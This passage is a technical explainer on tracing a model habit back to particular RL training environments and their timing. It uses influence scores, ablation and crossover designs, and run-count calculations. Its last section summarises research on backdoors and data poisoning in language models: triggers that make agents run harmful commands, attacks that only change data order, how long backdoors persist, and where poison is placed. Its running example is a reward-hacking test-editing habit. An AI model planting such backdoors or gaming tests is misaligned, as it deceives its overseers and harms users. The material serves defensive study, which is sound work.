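Hu and colleagues also removed harmful records in every round. The filtered runs matched the performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while removing records at random made training worse. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the effects of individual records don't add up. They then trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the records and cut total training time to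 roughly a quarter.

These results show that the scores help choose training data. They don't confirm any particular estimate of what would have happened without a record, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation. Rege considers the framework a stand-in for re-collecting the data over a very short window.

### Following an effect across rounds

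A sample's effect can also change sign after the round ends. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of removing individual samples in LunarLander, where an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Two samples that helped stabilize the craft looked harmful at first but proved beneficial over more rounds. Scores limited to one round also tended to overestimate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode.

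Their method aims at the recollection counterfactual. If *z* is a sample used in one update, the method follows the difference δ between the weights with and without it through each later update:

δ after update = (*I* − η*H*) δ before update + *B* δ at start of round.

Liu and colleagues call the first term the optimization effect and the second the sampling effect. The first is the term from trajectory-specific leave-one-out, where *H* is the curvature of the loss on the batch. The matrix *B* combines how a change in the weights alters the chance of each sampled action with how training on that action moves the model. Dropping *B* leaves an estimate of replay. According to Rege, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Non-local data attribution for on-policy reinforcement learning* (2026), also used replay with the later batches fixed.

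Liu and colleagues compared the two versions by removing subsets of the data from PPO training on two simulated robots, then retraining with new attempts from the altered model. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Step-by-step gradient match | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
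| Optimization and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The sampling effect made almost no difference. But the experiment covered only two consecutive rounds, so a change in the first could affect the data only once. The correlations are also all low, which would make a modest benefit hard to see. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect can remain relatively small over many rounds, but they assume that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the removed sample. They leave open the question of when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

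When the model generates its own training data, an early difference in a rare habit is likely to grow if the habit earns reward. In the test-editing example, the early environment creates a difference of 1.65 in the log-odds of editing. Under replay, the difference stays at 1.65 through the later stage. Under recollection, it grows to about 6.5, entirely because the model samples extra edits and then learns from them.

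Liu and colleagues built a data filter from the version that omits the sampling effect and takes less compute. It scores samples from a window of up to five rounds, removes the most harmful, and retrains the model on the rest. On six control tasks, it needed an average of 42.8% fewer new attempts to match standard training. On the toxicity task with GPT-Neo, it was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as filtering within single rounds. Replay is evidently useful for choosing data over a few rounds, but the researchers warn that longer windows make the recorded attempts increasingly unlike those the altered model would produce.

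### Methods for language models and verifiable rewards

Several methods adapt influence scores to the training of reasoning models. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters the model's attempts before a PPO update by comparing the gradient from each attempt with the gradient from a validation set. The paper reports that the scores detect most unfaithful reasoning but depend on the quality of the validation set. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) covers training with verifiable rewards, such as a check of a mathematical answer. It uses attempts collected in advance to estimate the influence of training data, which avoids generating new ones.

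These methods differ in what they score and in what they assume about later data.

| Method | What receives a score | Data after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A record in the current batch | Not considered beyond the round |
| *Learning from the Right Rollouts* | An attempt in the current batch | Not considered beyond a short window |
| Liu and colleagues, optimization only | One use of a sample | As recorded |
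| Liu and colleagues, both effects | One use of a sample | Gathered by the altered model |
| *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* | A prompt or other training sample | Replaced by attempts collected in advance |

Another approach scores a training sample by how much removing it would change the final training reward. Rege points out that this can combine every use of the sample into one score. A developer who wants to know whether an environment mattered early or late in training would have to score each use separately.

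*Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, addresses a different problem: gradient methods need a smooth measure of behavior, but a habit may be easier to recognize than to express as a formula. *Bergson* suggests sampling several responses to a prompt that brings out the habit, having a language model grade how strongly each one shows it, and using the GRPO loss on those grades as the measure. A developer could then search for the source of a habit like the reviewer notes. This approach doesn't account for changes in later data, because GRPO supplies only the measure of behavior.

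Whichever counterfactual a method targets, its scores may reflect something simpler than the source of the behavior. In Nautiyal's planted-behavior experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ranking training steps by gradient size alone found relevant steps at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate of chance. On two of three random seeds, this matched or beat the best method that took the behavior into account. A developer whose attribution score does much better than chance should therefore also compare it with gradient size.

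The gradient from the tokens that triggered the planted behavior gave a more specific signal, and on all three seeds it lined up with a measure built from the places where the behavior occurred. Nautiyal knew the trigger in advance, but a developer investigating an unexpected habit usually doesn't.

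## Which experiments can separate an environment's content from its timing?

The most obvious experiment, deleting the suspected environment and training again, changes the timing of the training as well as its content. The run gets shorter, and every later environment comes earlier, when the model has learned less. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates and usually falls during a run, may also be higher at that point.

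Suppose the learning rate falls during training, so that the first stage moves a behavior's score 80% of the way to its environment's target, the second 50%, and the third 20%. The first environment has no effect on the score, the second has a target of +1, and the third has a target of −1. The score starts at 0, stays there through the first stage, rises to 0.50 in the second, and falls to 0.20 in the third. If the developer deletes the first environment and runs the other two one stage earlier, the score rises to 0.80 and then falls to −0.10. The ablation makes the first environment appear to have an effect of 0.30, but the difference comes entirely from moving the other two to earlier stages.

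### Three kinds of ablation

The developer can avoid this error by keeping the environment's place in the schedule. They can train on a neutral environment for the same number of steps, or keep the steps but give the environment's attempts zero weight so that they don't change the model. In the example, both methods give the correct answer of zero.

| Ablation | What happens to the other environments | What the comparison measures |
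|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Later ones move up | The environment, a shorter run and new timing for everything after it |
| Replacement | They keep their places and learning rates | The environment compared with its substitute |
| Zero weight | They keep their places and learning rates | The environment compared with no training in those steps |

Deletion is still the right test if the developer plans to drop the environment from the next run and start the later ones earlier, because that run will have the same side effects.

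When several environments share each batch, giving the suspected environment zero weight increases the others' influence on the updates. Adam scales its updates by past gradient sizes, so even if the suspected environment had supplied half the gradient, the updates soon return to nearly their old size, and the other environments now determine them entirely. In a stage with only one environment, it's safest to skip the optimizer's update altogether, because a long series of zero gradients shrinks Adam's running average of gradient sizes and can make the first updates of the next stage unusually large.

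Replacing an environment requires a substitute that does not affect the behavior being studied. The developer can check this by measuring the behavior before and after training on the substitute alone. The best substitute is often a repaired version of the same environment, like the patched coding tasks in the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, because it also gives the model the general practice that the original tasks provided.

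### Swapping two environments

Replacing an environment shows the effect of its content at one position in the curriculum. To learn about timing, the developer has to move the environment, and the simplest way is to swap its position with another environment's.

Medical researchers have long used a similar design, the crossover trial. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) describes its basic form, in which some patients take treatment A and then B while others take B and then A. Each patient serves as their own control, so in theory the trial needs only half as many patients as one that gives each patient a single treatment. The main danger is carryover, when the first treatment still has an effect during the second period. Researchers try to prevent it with a washout, a treatment-free period long enough for the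 first treatment's effect to disappear.

A model has no washout period, because its weights don't change between training on A and training on B. Training on something neutral in between may weaken A's effect, but it also changes the model and may only mask what the model learned from A. Li and colleagues say that the crossover design is inappropriate when the first treatment permanently changes the patient's condition, as a vaccine can. Training is more like such a treatment than like a drug that wears off.

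Developers, unlike doctors, can start both orders from identical copies of the same subject. This leaves no differences between subjects for the crossover design to remove, so the design loses its main statistical advantage. Comparing only the first stages avoids carryover, at least from anything after the copied checkpoint.

In the example with opposing environments, the model trained on A scores 0.80 after the first stage and the one trained on B scores −0.80, a difference of 1.60. The usual crossover analysis compares the scores after A and after B within each run and averages the two orders, which gives 1.44. If the developer instead compares how much the score changed during each stage, the result is 2.24. Both 1.44 and 2.24 differ from 1.60 only because of carryover.

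Some researchers test for carryover first and, if they find it, use only the data from the first period. According to Li and colleagues, this procedure biases the estimates. A developer therefore shouldn't combine the results from the two orders just because a small experiment found no significant difference between them.

Swapping A and B also can't show why their order matters. B comes second only when it follows A, so the swap can't separate the effect of B's position from the effect of its predecessor. Adding a neutral environment N solves much of this problem. The developer adds an early slot and a late slot to the schedule, leaves everything else in place, and trains three models. In the example, B is in the middle of the run.

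| Run | Early slot | Middle | Late slot | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A early | A | B | N | −0.64 |
| A late | N | B | A | +0.64 |
| Without A | N | B | N | −0.80 |

These runs give the same content effects of A as before, 0.16 early and 1.44 late. Moving A from early to late, without moving any other environment, raises the final score by 1.28. This equals the difference between the two content effects because both use the same baseline.

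### Balanced orders

The three-run design suits a single suspect. A developer who wants to compare several environments can choose a set of orders that varies the position and predecessor of each one. For four environments, these four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each environment appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. By the definitions in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* (Jiang and Chinchilli, 2026), the design is uniform and balanced for first-order carryover, meaning carryover from the treatment just before. Psychologists and nutrition researchers use the same arrangement. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, a study of how people judge sentences, calls it a Williams design.

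Six environments have 720 possible orders, but six are enough to put each environment in every position once and directly after every other environment once: ABFCED, BCADFE, CDBEAF, DECFBA, EFDACB and FAEBDC. *Effects of Oral Exposure Duration and Gastric Energy Content on Appetite Ratings* used six orders balanced this way for its six conditions. With an odd number of treatments, one square (a set with as many orders as treatments) can't achieve this balance, so the drug trial *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)* used two squares. Five environments would therefore need ten orders.

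Orders chosen without such a plan can make effects impossible to separate. In two of the three orders Hua and colleagues tried, Calendar came right after Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, in that sequence, so nobody can tell from those two runs whether Calendar's score depended on its position or on what came before it.

The standard analysis of a balanced design adds up separate effects. For a stage in position *j* that uses environment *e* after environment *f*, the model is

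score after the stage = μ + π*ⱼ* + τ*ₑ* + λ*_f* + error,

where μ is the overall average, π*ⱼ* is the effect of the position, τ*ₑ* is the effect of the environment's content, and λ*_f* is the carryover from the environment before it. The first stage has no carryover term. Four orders of four stages give 16 scores, from which the developer has to estimate 10 independent quantities.

This works well for environments that pull a score toward fixed targets. If each stage closes 80% of the distance to its target, the score afterward is 0.8 times the current target, plus 0.16 times the previous one, plus what remains from earlier stages, starting with 0.032 times the target two stages back. The model leaves out only what remains from those earlier stages.

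Priming is a much harder case. In the test-editing example, let A be the environment that primed the habit, B the coding environment with the faulty reward, and C and D neutral environments. The habit ends at 91% in the two orders where A comes anywhere before B, and at about 8% in the other two. This pattern is easy to see in the four final rates, but the additive model misses it. Fitted to all 16 scores, the model puts A's content effect about 21 points below average and its carryover about 6 points below average, so A looks harmless even though it made the habit possible.

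The model fails here because it assumes A has the same carryover whatever comes next, and because it leaves out A's effect on B when C comes between them. It also assumes that content and position don't interact. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* lists the same assumption, that the difference between treatments doesn't depend on the period, as a limitation of crossover trials. But developers often want to know whether an environment's effect depends on its position. Balanced orders are therefore best for finding out which environments matter on average, and the developer should look at the raw results before fitting a model.

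Jiang and Chinchilli use a strongly balanced design when they want a separate carryover term for every treatment. In this design each treatment must also follow itself, which a researcher can arrange by repeating the last period, as in ABDCC. In training, the repeated period also shows the effect of a second consecutive round of the same environment.

### Branching from saved checkpoints

A cheaper approach than full runs in several orders is to start from checkpoints saved at different times in one run, and train each for a short block on either the suspected environment or its neutral substitute. For a checkpoint with weights θ*ₜ*, this gives

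immediate content effect at time *t* = *B*(θ*ₜ* after the environment) − *B*(θ*ₜ* after the substitute).

Repeating this at several checkpoints shows how the immediate effect changes during the run. The developer continues both branches through the rest of the schedule to find out how much of the effect remains, which takes far more compute when the block comes early.

If each block uses the learning rate that applied at its point in the run, the comparison includes the effect of the learning rate schedule. Using the same rate for every block removes that effect, so any difference comes from the state of the model. A developer who wants to know why timing matters may need to run both versions.

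Branching is most useful for an environment that came late in training, because every checkpoint before it is free of its influence. If the environment came first, only the starting checkpoint is free of its influence, and adding the environment to a later checkpoint measures only the effect of a second exposure. Testing a first exposure late in training then requires a new run that omits the environment until that point.

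A training run that returns to the same environment several times, with other training in between, resembles an N-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatments. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* explains that researchers sometimes ignore the first measurements after each switch, hoping that carryover from the previous treatment has ended before the later ones, but that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. Carryover is also hard to estimate from one patient who switches only a few times, or from a finished run with two or three blocks of the suspected environment.

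### Changing one feature of an environment

Even a perfect replacement test shows only that something in the environment caused the behavior. To find out what, the developer can change one feature and keep the tasks, number of steps and position in the curriculum the same.

Students at Stanford tested the suggestion by Xi and colleagues that BabyAI's list of available actions had damaged shopping performance. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI for 300 steps. They gave one copy the list at every turn and the other only a few fixed examples of how to write an action.

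| Model | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Trained with list | 32.1% | 27.3% | 1.3% |
| Trained without list | 32.3% | 28.1% | 1.3% |

Removing the list from the BabyAI test lowered the two trained models' scores by similar amounts, 4.8 and 4.2 points, and lowered the untrained model's score by more. Adding a similar list to AlfWorld didn't help either trained model. The students concluded that the list did not cause the poor transfer.

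The design is sound, but the result is weak evidence against the explanation. A score of 1.3% on AlfWorld is one success in 80 games, which left almost no room to detect harm. The training also had little effect, whereas Xi and colleagues raised a same-sized model's BabyAI score from 61.8 to 86.6 and saw its AlfWorld score fall from 13.2 to 4.5. The sharp drop in shopping performance occurred in Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, but the students tested neither that model nor that task, and they trained each version only once. A more convincing test would first reproduce the damage and then check whether removing the list prevents it.

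Testing a feature at only one position in the curriculum doesn't measure the effect of timing. But a developer who has found the harmful feature can use the version of the environment without it as the neutral environment in the three-run design.

### How many runs are enough?

The developer also needs enough runs to tell an order effect from the variation between random seeds. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the standard formula for comparing two versions of a run. To detect a true difference Δ when results vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, each version needs about

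*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Verma's own experiments, σ was about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point difference requires 16 runs per version and a 3-point difference requires 44.

The formula needs the variation between separate training runs. Retesting one finished model, as Hua and colleagues did, or comparing neighboring checkpoints in one run measures a different kind of variation and usually makes the experiment look more precise than it is.

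Published figures for this variation differ a good deal. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports standard deviations over three training seeds for a 4-billion-parameter model, most between 1 and 3 points but one as high as 6.9. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a margin of about 2 points in the estimated performance ceiling of three large reinforcement learning runs. Both papers measure skills that the training was meant to improve. Side effects can vary too. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the same data, received harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

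The table applies Verma's formula to three order effects from earlier sections. It shows the number of runs needed for each order.

| Order effect | σ = 3 points | σ = 5 points | σ = 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 points (average negotiation score, planned versus arbitrary order) | 8 | 23 | 44 |
| 7.0 points (average held-out gap between agents) | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 points (refusal lost, safety text first versus last) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

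The smallest numbers are too low, because the developer also has to estimate σ from the same few runs. Adding one or two runs per order is a reasonable correction.

The variation also depends on the behavior. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied enough across three seeds to overturn five conclusions the researchers had already written down. With all three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Developers therefore have to measure σ for the unexpected habit itself instead of using the σ of a benchmark score.

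Reducing σ can help more than adding runs, because the number of runs needed depends on σ². Verma found that one model trained in a compressed 4-bit format varied about a third as much as the 16-bit version, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Branches from one checkpoint may also vary less than full runs, since they share most of their history. But the result then applies to that shared history, and another run of the same recipe might respond differently.

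The number of runs needed also depends on the design. In the invented table from the first section, the content effect was 4 points early and 16 points late. With σ at 5 points, showing that those two effects differ takes about 6 runs in each of the four cells, or 24 in total. In the three-run design, the same 12-point difference comes from directly comparing two kinds of run, so the formula gives 3 runs of each kind. Even 5 of each plus 5 baseline runs is only 15 in total.

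### Learning about timing from one run

Since these numbers are out of reach for most large models, researchers have looked for ways to estimate timing effects from a single run. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, predict the result of any order of the same batches. They train once, save the checkpoint θ*ₜ* at each step, and calculate the update that every batch would have produced at every checkpoint, including batches the model didn't use at that point. They also calculate how each update would change if the weights were slightly different. When a new order takes the model to weights γ*ₜ* instead of θ*ₜ*, the update from batch *b* is approximately

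update at γ*ₜ* ≈ update at θ*ₜ* + (γ*ₜ* − θ*ₜ*) × slope of the update at θ*ₜ*.

In the example with opposing environments, a recorded run of A then B passes through a score of 0.80, where A's update is only 0.16. A model trained on B first would be at −0.80, so the method adds a correction of 1.28 and estimates an update of 1.44. This is exactly the update A would produce after B, which the attribution scores from a single run couldn't provide. The estimate is exact only because the curvature is constant. Nearly all of it comes from the correction, so in a real model it is only as accurate as the assumption that the curvature is constant between the two scores.

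Yang, Li and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 636 million parameters, using encyclopedia text divided into 8 to 256 batches. For each number of batches, they trained the model in ten random orders and compared the method's estimate of perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, with the true value. Their baseline was a random guess between the best and worst true results. The method's error was 20% to 56% smaller than the baseline's, or 22% to 59% smaller with a second correction.

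This sounds better than it is, because always guessing the middle of the range would reduce the error by 25% if the true results were spread evenly over that range. The simpler version did about that well, or only slightly better, in five of the six tests. It was more successful at choosing good orders. With 256 batches, the best order it helped to find had a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order and 1.365 for the best of the usual curriculum methods.

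The preparation requires a calculation for every pair of checkpoint and batch. By the paper's count, that is as many gradient calculations as retraining the model once for each batch in the run, so the approach makes most sense for comparing many orders. The researchers still found it faster than retraining in all their settings, by a factor of up to 132.6. They didn't test reinforcement learning, where a different order would also change the attempts in each batch.

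Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measure timing effects without predicting any other run. They ask how much training on a text at step *g* improves the model's prediction of that text at a later checkpoint *c*. The model also improves on texts it has never seen, so they subtract that general improvement:

effect = (change on texts used at step *g*) − (change on held-out texts),

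with both changes measured from just before step *g* to checkpoint *c*. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups of texts would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, using 14,300 training passages, 2,000 held-out passages and 96 checkpoints. The immediate effect of training on a text was stronger early in training, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. But by the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the early texts, and the last texts had the strongest remaining effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that larger updates make a model learn more from the current text and also forget more of what it learned before. An earlier study of the same models found no effect of position,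 which Lesci and colleagues attribute to differences in measures and statistics.

One run was enough to measure timing here because the training order was random. Early and late texts were alike on average, so differences in how well the model remembered them came from when it trained on them. A handful of environments can't provide that comparison because each one is different. But a developer could randomly assign one environment's tasks to an early or late block, then measure how well the model remembers each group.

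This method wouldn't work for a habit that spreads to tasks the model didn't train on. Suppose an environment raises a habit from 2% to 20% on the tasks the model trained on, and from 2% to 19% on similar tasks it never saw. The method would estimate an effect of 1 point. That is correct for the effect of training on those particular tasks, but the environment as a whole added about 18 points.

### A sequence of tests for one finished run

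The table lists possible tests for a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps, in which the suspected environment filled steps 601 to 700. It also shows how much new training each test needs, measured in full runs. Tests 3 to 6 use three seeds for each version.

| Test | New training | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the habit at every checkpoint | None | When the habit appeared |
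| 2. Have every checkpoint attempt the environment's tasks, and grade the attempts without training | None | Whether the reward would have favored the habit at each point |
| 3. From step 600, train for 100 steps on the environment or its repaired version | 0.6 | The immediate content effect at the original position |
| 4. Continue those six branches to the end | 1.8 | How much of the effect survives |
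| 5. Repeat test 3 from the starting checkpoint and from step 300 | 1.2 | The immediate content effect at two earlier positions |
| 6. Train the three-run design with an early and a late slot | 7.8 | The final content effect at both positions |

The second test extends OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without creature words to other points in training. If attempts with the habit score above the average for their group at step 600 but never occur at step 100, the environment probably couldn't have taught the habit that early. This test takes about as much computation as generating attempts for 11 training steps. It can't show whether the habit would spread to other tasks, so the third test is still worthwhile.

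The finished run shouldn't count as one of the three seeds. The developer is investigating it because it showed the habit, so including it would tend to exaggerate the effect. With three seeds per version and a σ of 5, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points by Verma's formula, and somewhat larger in practice. A rise from almost no conversations to a quarter of them would be easy to confirm, but a rise of 3 points would not.

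Many developers can stop after the third test, or even after the second if it reveals a faulty reward they can repair. The fifth and sixth tests are for developers who want to keep the environment and need to decide where to put it in the next run. In the sixth test, the late version can start from a checkpoint of the run without the environment, saved just before the late slot, which saves about two full runs over three seeds.

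If the suspected environment had instead filled the first 100 steps, the first four tests would still work, but continuing the six branches would take 5.4 runs instead of 1.8. The fifth test would need new checkpoints from a model that had never trained on the environment. The repaired branches of the fourth test can provide these, so a developer should save checkpoints while training those branches.

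## Can the order of training hide a poisoned environment?

The experiments described so far assume that nobody planted the unexpected behavior on purpose. But someone could poison the training data by altering it to teach the model something harmful. The result is often a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

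The order of training can mislead an investigator in two ways. Poisoned data may have no visible effect until a later, harmless stage brings the behavior out, so the harmless stage looks responsible. Or all the data may be harmless, and the order itself may cause the damage.

### When a harmless stage looks responsible

Hu, Hu and colleagues describe a clear case of delay in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned 0.1% of that text so that the model would run a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. They then gave every model the same clean training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning with GRPO on command-line tasks.

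The models seldom produced the command after pretraining, which the researchers attribute to the models not having learned the chat format yet. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO, and 92.7% after GRPO.

A developer comparing checkpoints would see the behavior appear during fine-tuning and might search the fine-tuning data for a cause that isn't there. Skipping fine-tuning would seem to confirm the suspicion, because the behavior would stay hidden. In a control, models pretrained without the poison went through the same later stages and never produced the command, which shows that the fine-tuning data didn't teach it. A developer who can't afford new pretraining could fine-tune the same pretrained model on different clean data. If the behavior still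 appears, the original fine-tuning data probably didn't teach it.

The poisoned models showed few other signs of poisoning. After pretraining, their average benchmark scores were within one point of the clean models' scores, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

### Harm from the order of clean data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker who controls only the order of the data can damage a model. Their explanation extends the earlier formula for two environments to *N* batches. If *g*ⱼ and *H*ⱼ are the gradient and Hessian of batch *j* at the starting weights θ, plain gradient descent ends at about

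θ − η Σ *g*ⱼ + η² Σ *H*ⱼ *g*ₖ,

where the last sum covers every pair in which batch *k* comes before batch *j*. Only that sum depends on the order. A thousand batches form about 500,000 pairs. A random order leaves it to chance which batch in each pair comes first, while a deliberate order can make many small effects add up.

The researchers trained classifiers on images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on news articles from AGNews. They either changed the order of whole batches or regrouped the examples into different batches. The table shows test accuracy for four harmful arrangements of each kind.

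| Data | Normal training | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Regrouping did more damage than the table shows. The scores come from each model's best checkpoint, and for the regrouped runs that checkpoint came from the first pass through the data, before the attack began. Once the attack began, the image classifiers fell to roughly the level of guessing. Reordering whole batches did much less harm when the researchers drew new batches for every pass, lowering scores by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100.

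The damage could also persist after the attack ended. In one experiment, the attack affected only the tenth pass through CIFAR-10, but the model was still about 3 points worse at the hundredth pass.

Shumailov and colleagues even created a backdoor using only clean images, chosen so that their combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones. When the attacker had full access to the model, the most successful version of the attack made the model give the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of images with the trigger, compared with about 11% after normal training. Inspecting the images would reveal nothing wrong, but the attack also changed how often the model saw each image, so a reliable count of every use might expose it.

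Later results have been less dramatic. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that a harmful data order at the start of training modestly lowered accuracy but didn't stop the model from learning. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that changing the data order can shift accuracy between groups of people within a single pass through the data, mostly through the most recent updates, with relatively little change in overall accuracy. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy could miss such a shift.

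These experiments used supervised learning, mostly on small models, and they don't show that anyone could do the same to a large reinforcement learning run. Still, in the agent study by Xi and colleagues, swapping the order of two ordinary environments changed the score on a third by almost 27 points. A bad order could therefore do harm by accident, and an investigator who examined each environment separately would find nothing to fix.

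### Does planted behavior survive later training?

The first evidence from poisoned pretraining was mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They planted four behaviors separately. Three required a trigger, after which the model would write gibberish, repeat the user's prompt, or obey harmful requests. The fourth, favoring certain products or false facts, required no trigger. All except obedience to harmful requests measurably survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The gibberish behavior survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

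The backdoor failed to make the models measurably less safe, but the trigger still drastically changed their answers, which often became incoherent. Comparing answers with and without the trigger showed that later training hadn't erased the poison, which a safety test alone would have missed.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor either. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a model that acquired one during supervised fine-tuning and was then trained with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The model got better at the tasks but kept the backdoor. This fits the earlier argument about masking, because the trigger never appeared in those tasks.

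Training aimed at the behavior itself can work much better. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 100 examples of answering German questions in English were enough to weaken the backdoor substantially, but not to remove it. Similar training nearly eliminated a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

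That may not hold for every model. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models. A developer also has to know what a backdoor does before training against it.

### Does the position of the poison matter?

The main result of Souly and colleagues is that 250 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the training data, were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in every model they pretrained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A suspicious environment therefore can't be dismissed just because it was a tiny share of the run.

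The researchers tested whether the timing of poisoning in pretraining matters by taking three Pythia checkpoints, from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost the end. They trained each on up to ten batches of poisoned text at the same learning rate. After about four poisoned batches, all three had learned to switch to German, so the immediate effect hardly depended on timing. The test doesn't show how much of an early backdoor would have survived to the end of pretraining, because the researchers continued clean training only from the last checkpoint, where the backdoor weakened slowly over the roughly 1,000 remaining steps.

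Position mattered much more in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, with the poisoned examples at the start, at the end, or spread throughout. Spreading them out worked best. With 100 or more examples, placing them at the end worked about as well, while placing them at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

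The comparison between start and end reversed with only 20 poisoned examples, which left some backdoor when they came first but failed to create one when they came last. The clean examples must have made the model harder to poison without completely removing a backdoor it already had. Souly and colleagues call this path dependence and say they have no good explanation. The advantage of poisoning at the end also depended on a constant learning rate. When the rate fell during training, poison at the end had little effect because the last updates were small.

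An investigator can't assume that the latest suspicious data are the most likely source of a behavior. The likely source depends on how many suspicious examples there were, what training followed them, and the learning rate at the time.

No known study plants a behavior in a reinforcement learning environment and then moves that environment to different points in the run. In the closest work, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned prompts into training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks and left the grader unchanged. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the rate of harmful answers to requests with the trigger rose from 13.9% to 67.1%. They didn't vary the position of the poisoned prompts in the training run or report whether the backdoor survived later clean training.

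Their training records suggest that developers could monitor the spread of rewards. It narrowed on the poisoned prompts as the harmful behavior grew, while the overall reward and entropy looked normal. Developers would notice such a change more easily with separate reward records for each environment than with one average for the whole run.

### What helps a defender

An investigator first needs a reliable record of what the model trained on and when. Developers can make later changes to this record detectable by publishing a hash of each batch and checkpoint during training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a version of this method in which an outside verifier chooses some training steps and recomputes only those. *Training Witnesses* (2026) extends the record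 at each step to include the weights, the data and the internal state of the optimizer.

Spot checks are good at catching widespread falsification but poor at catching brief falsification. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a check in which the verifier picks random segments of a run after the developer has committed to the record, then reruns them. If a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier checks 20, it has a 2% chance of catching a single falsified segment and about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 100. A few hundred poisoned documents could fit into very few segments.

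Reinforcement learning needs a fuller log. *OVIG* (2026) presents a system that fixes the batch schedule before training so that a verifier can reconstruct it, but a schedule can't fix the model's own attempts in advance. The log therefore has to include those attempts, along with the rewards, the grader version and the inputs to any scheduler. Even a perfect log records only what happened, so if someone poisoned an environment before the run began, the log will contain the poisoned version.

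Randomizing the order protects against harm that depends on a particular sequence. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that shuffling the data greatly weakened one such attack on a fine-tuned model. This protection can fail if someone is able to try many random seeds and pick one that suits them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that developers commit to the seed in a way that others can verify.

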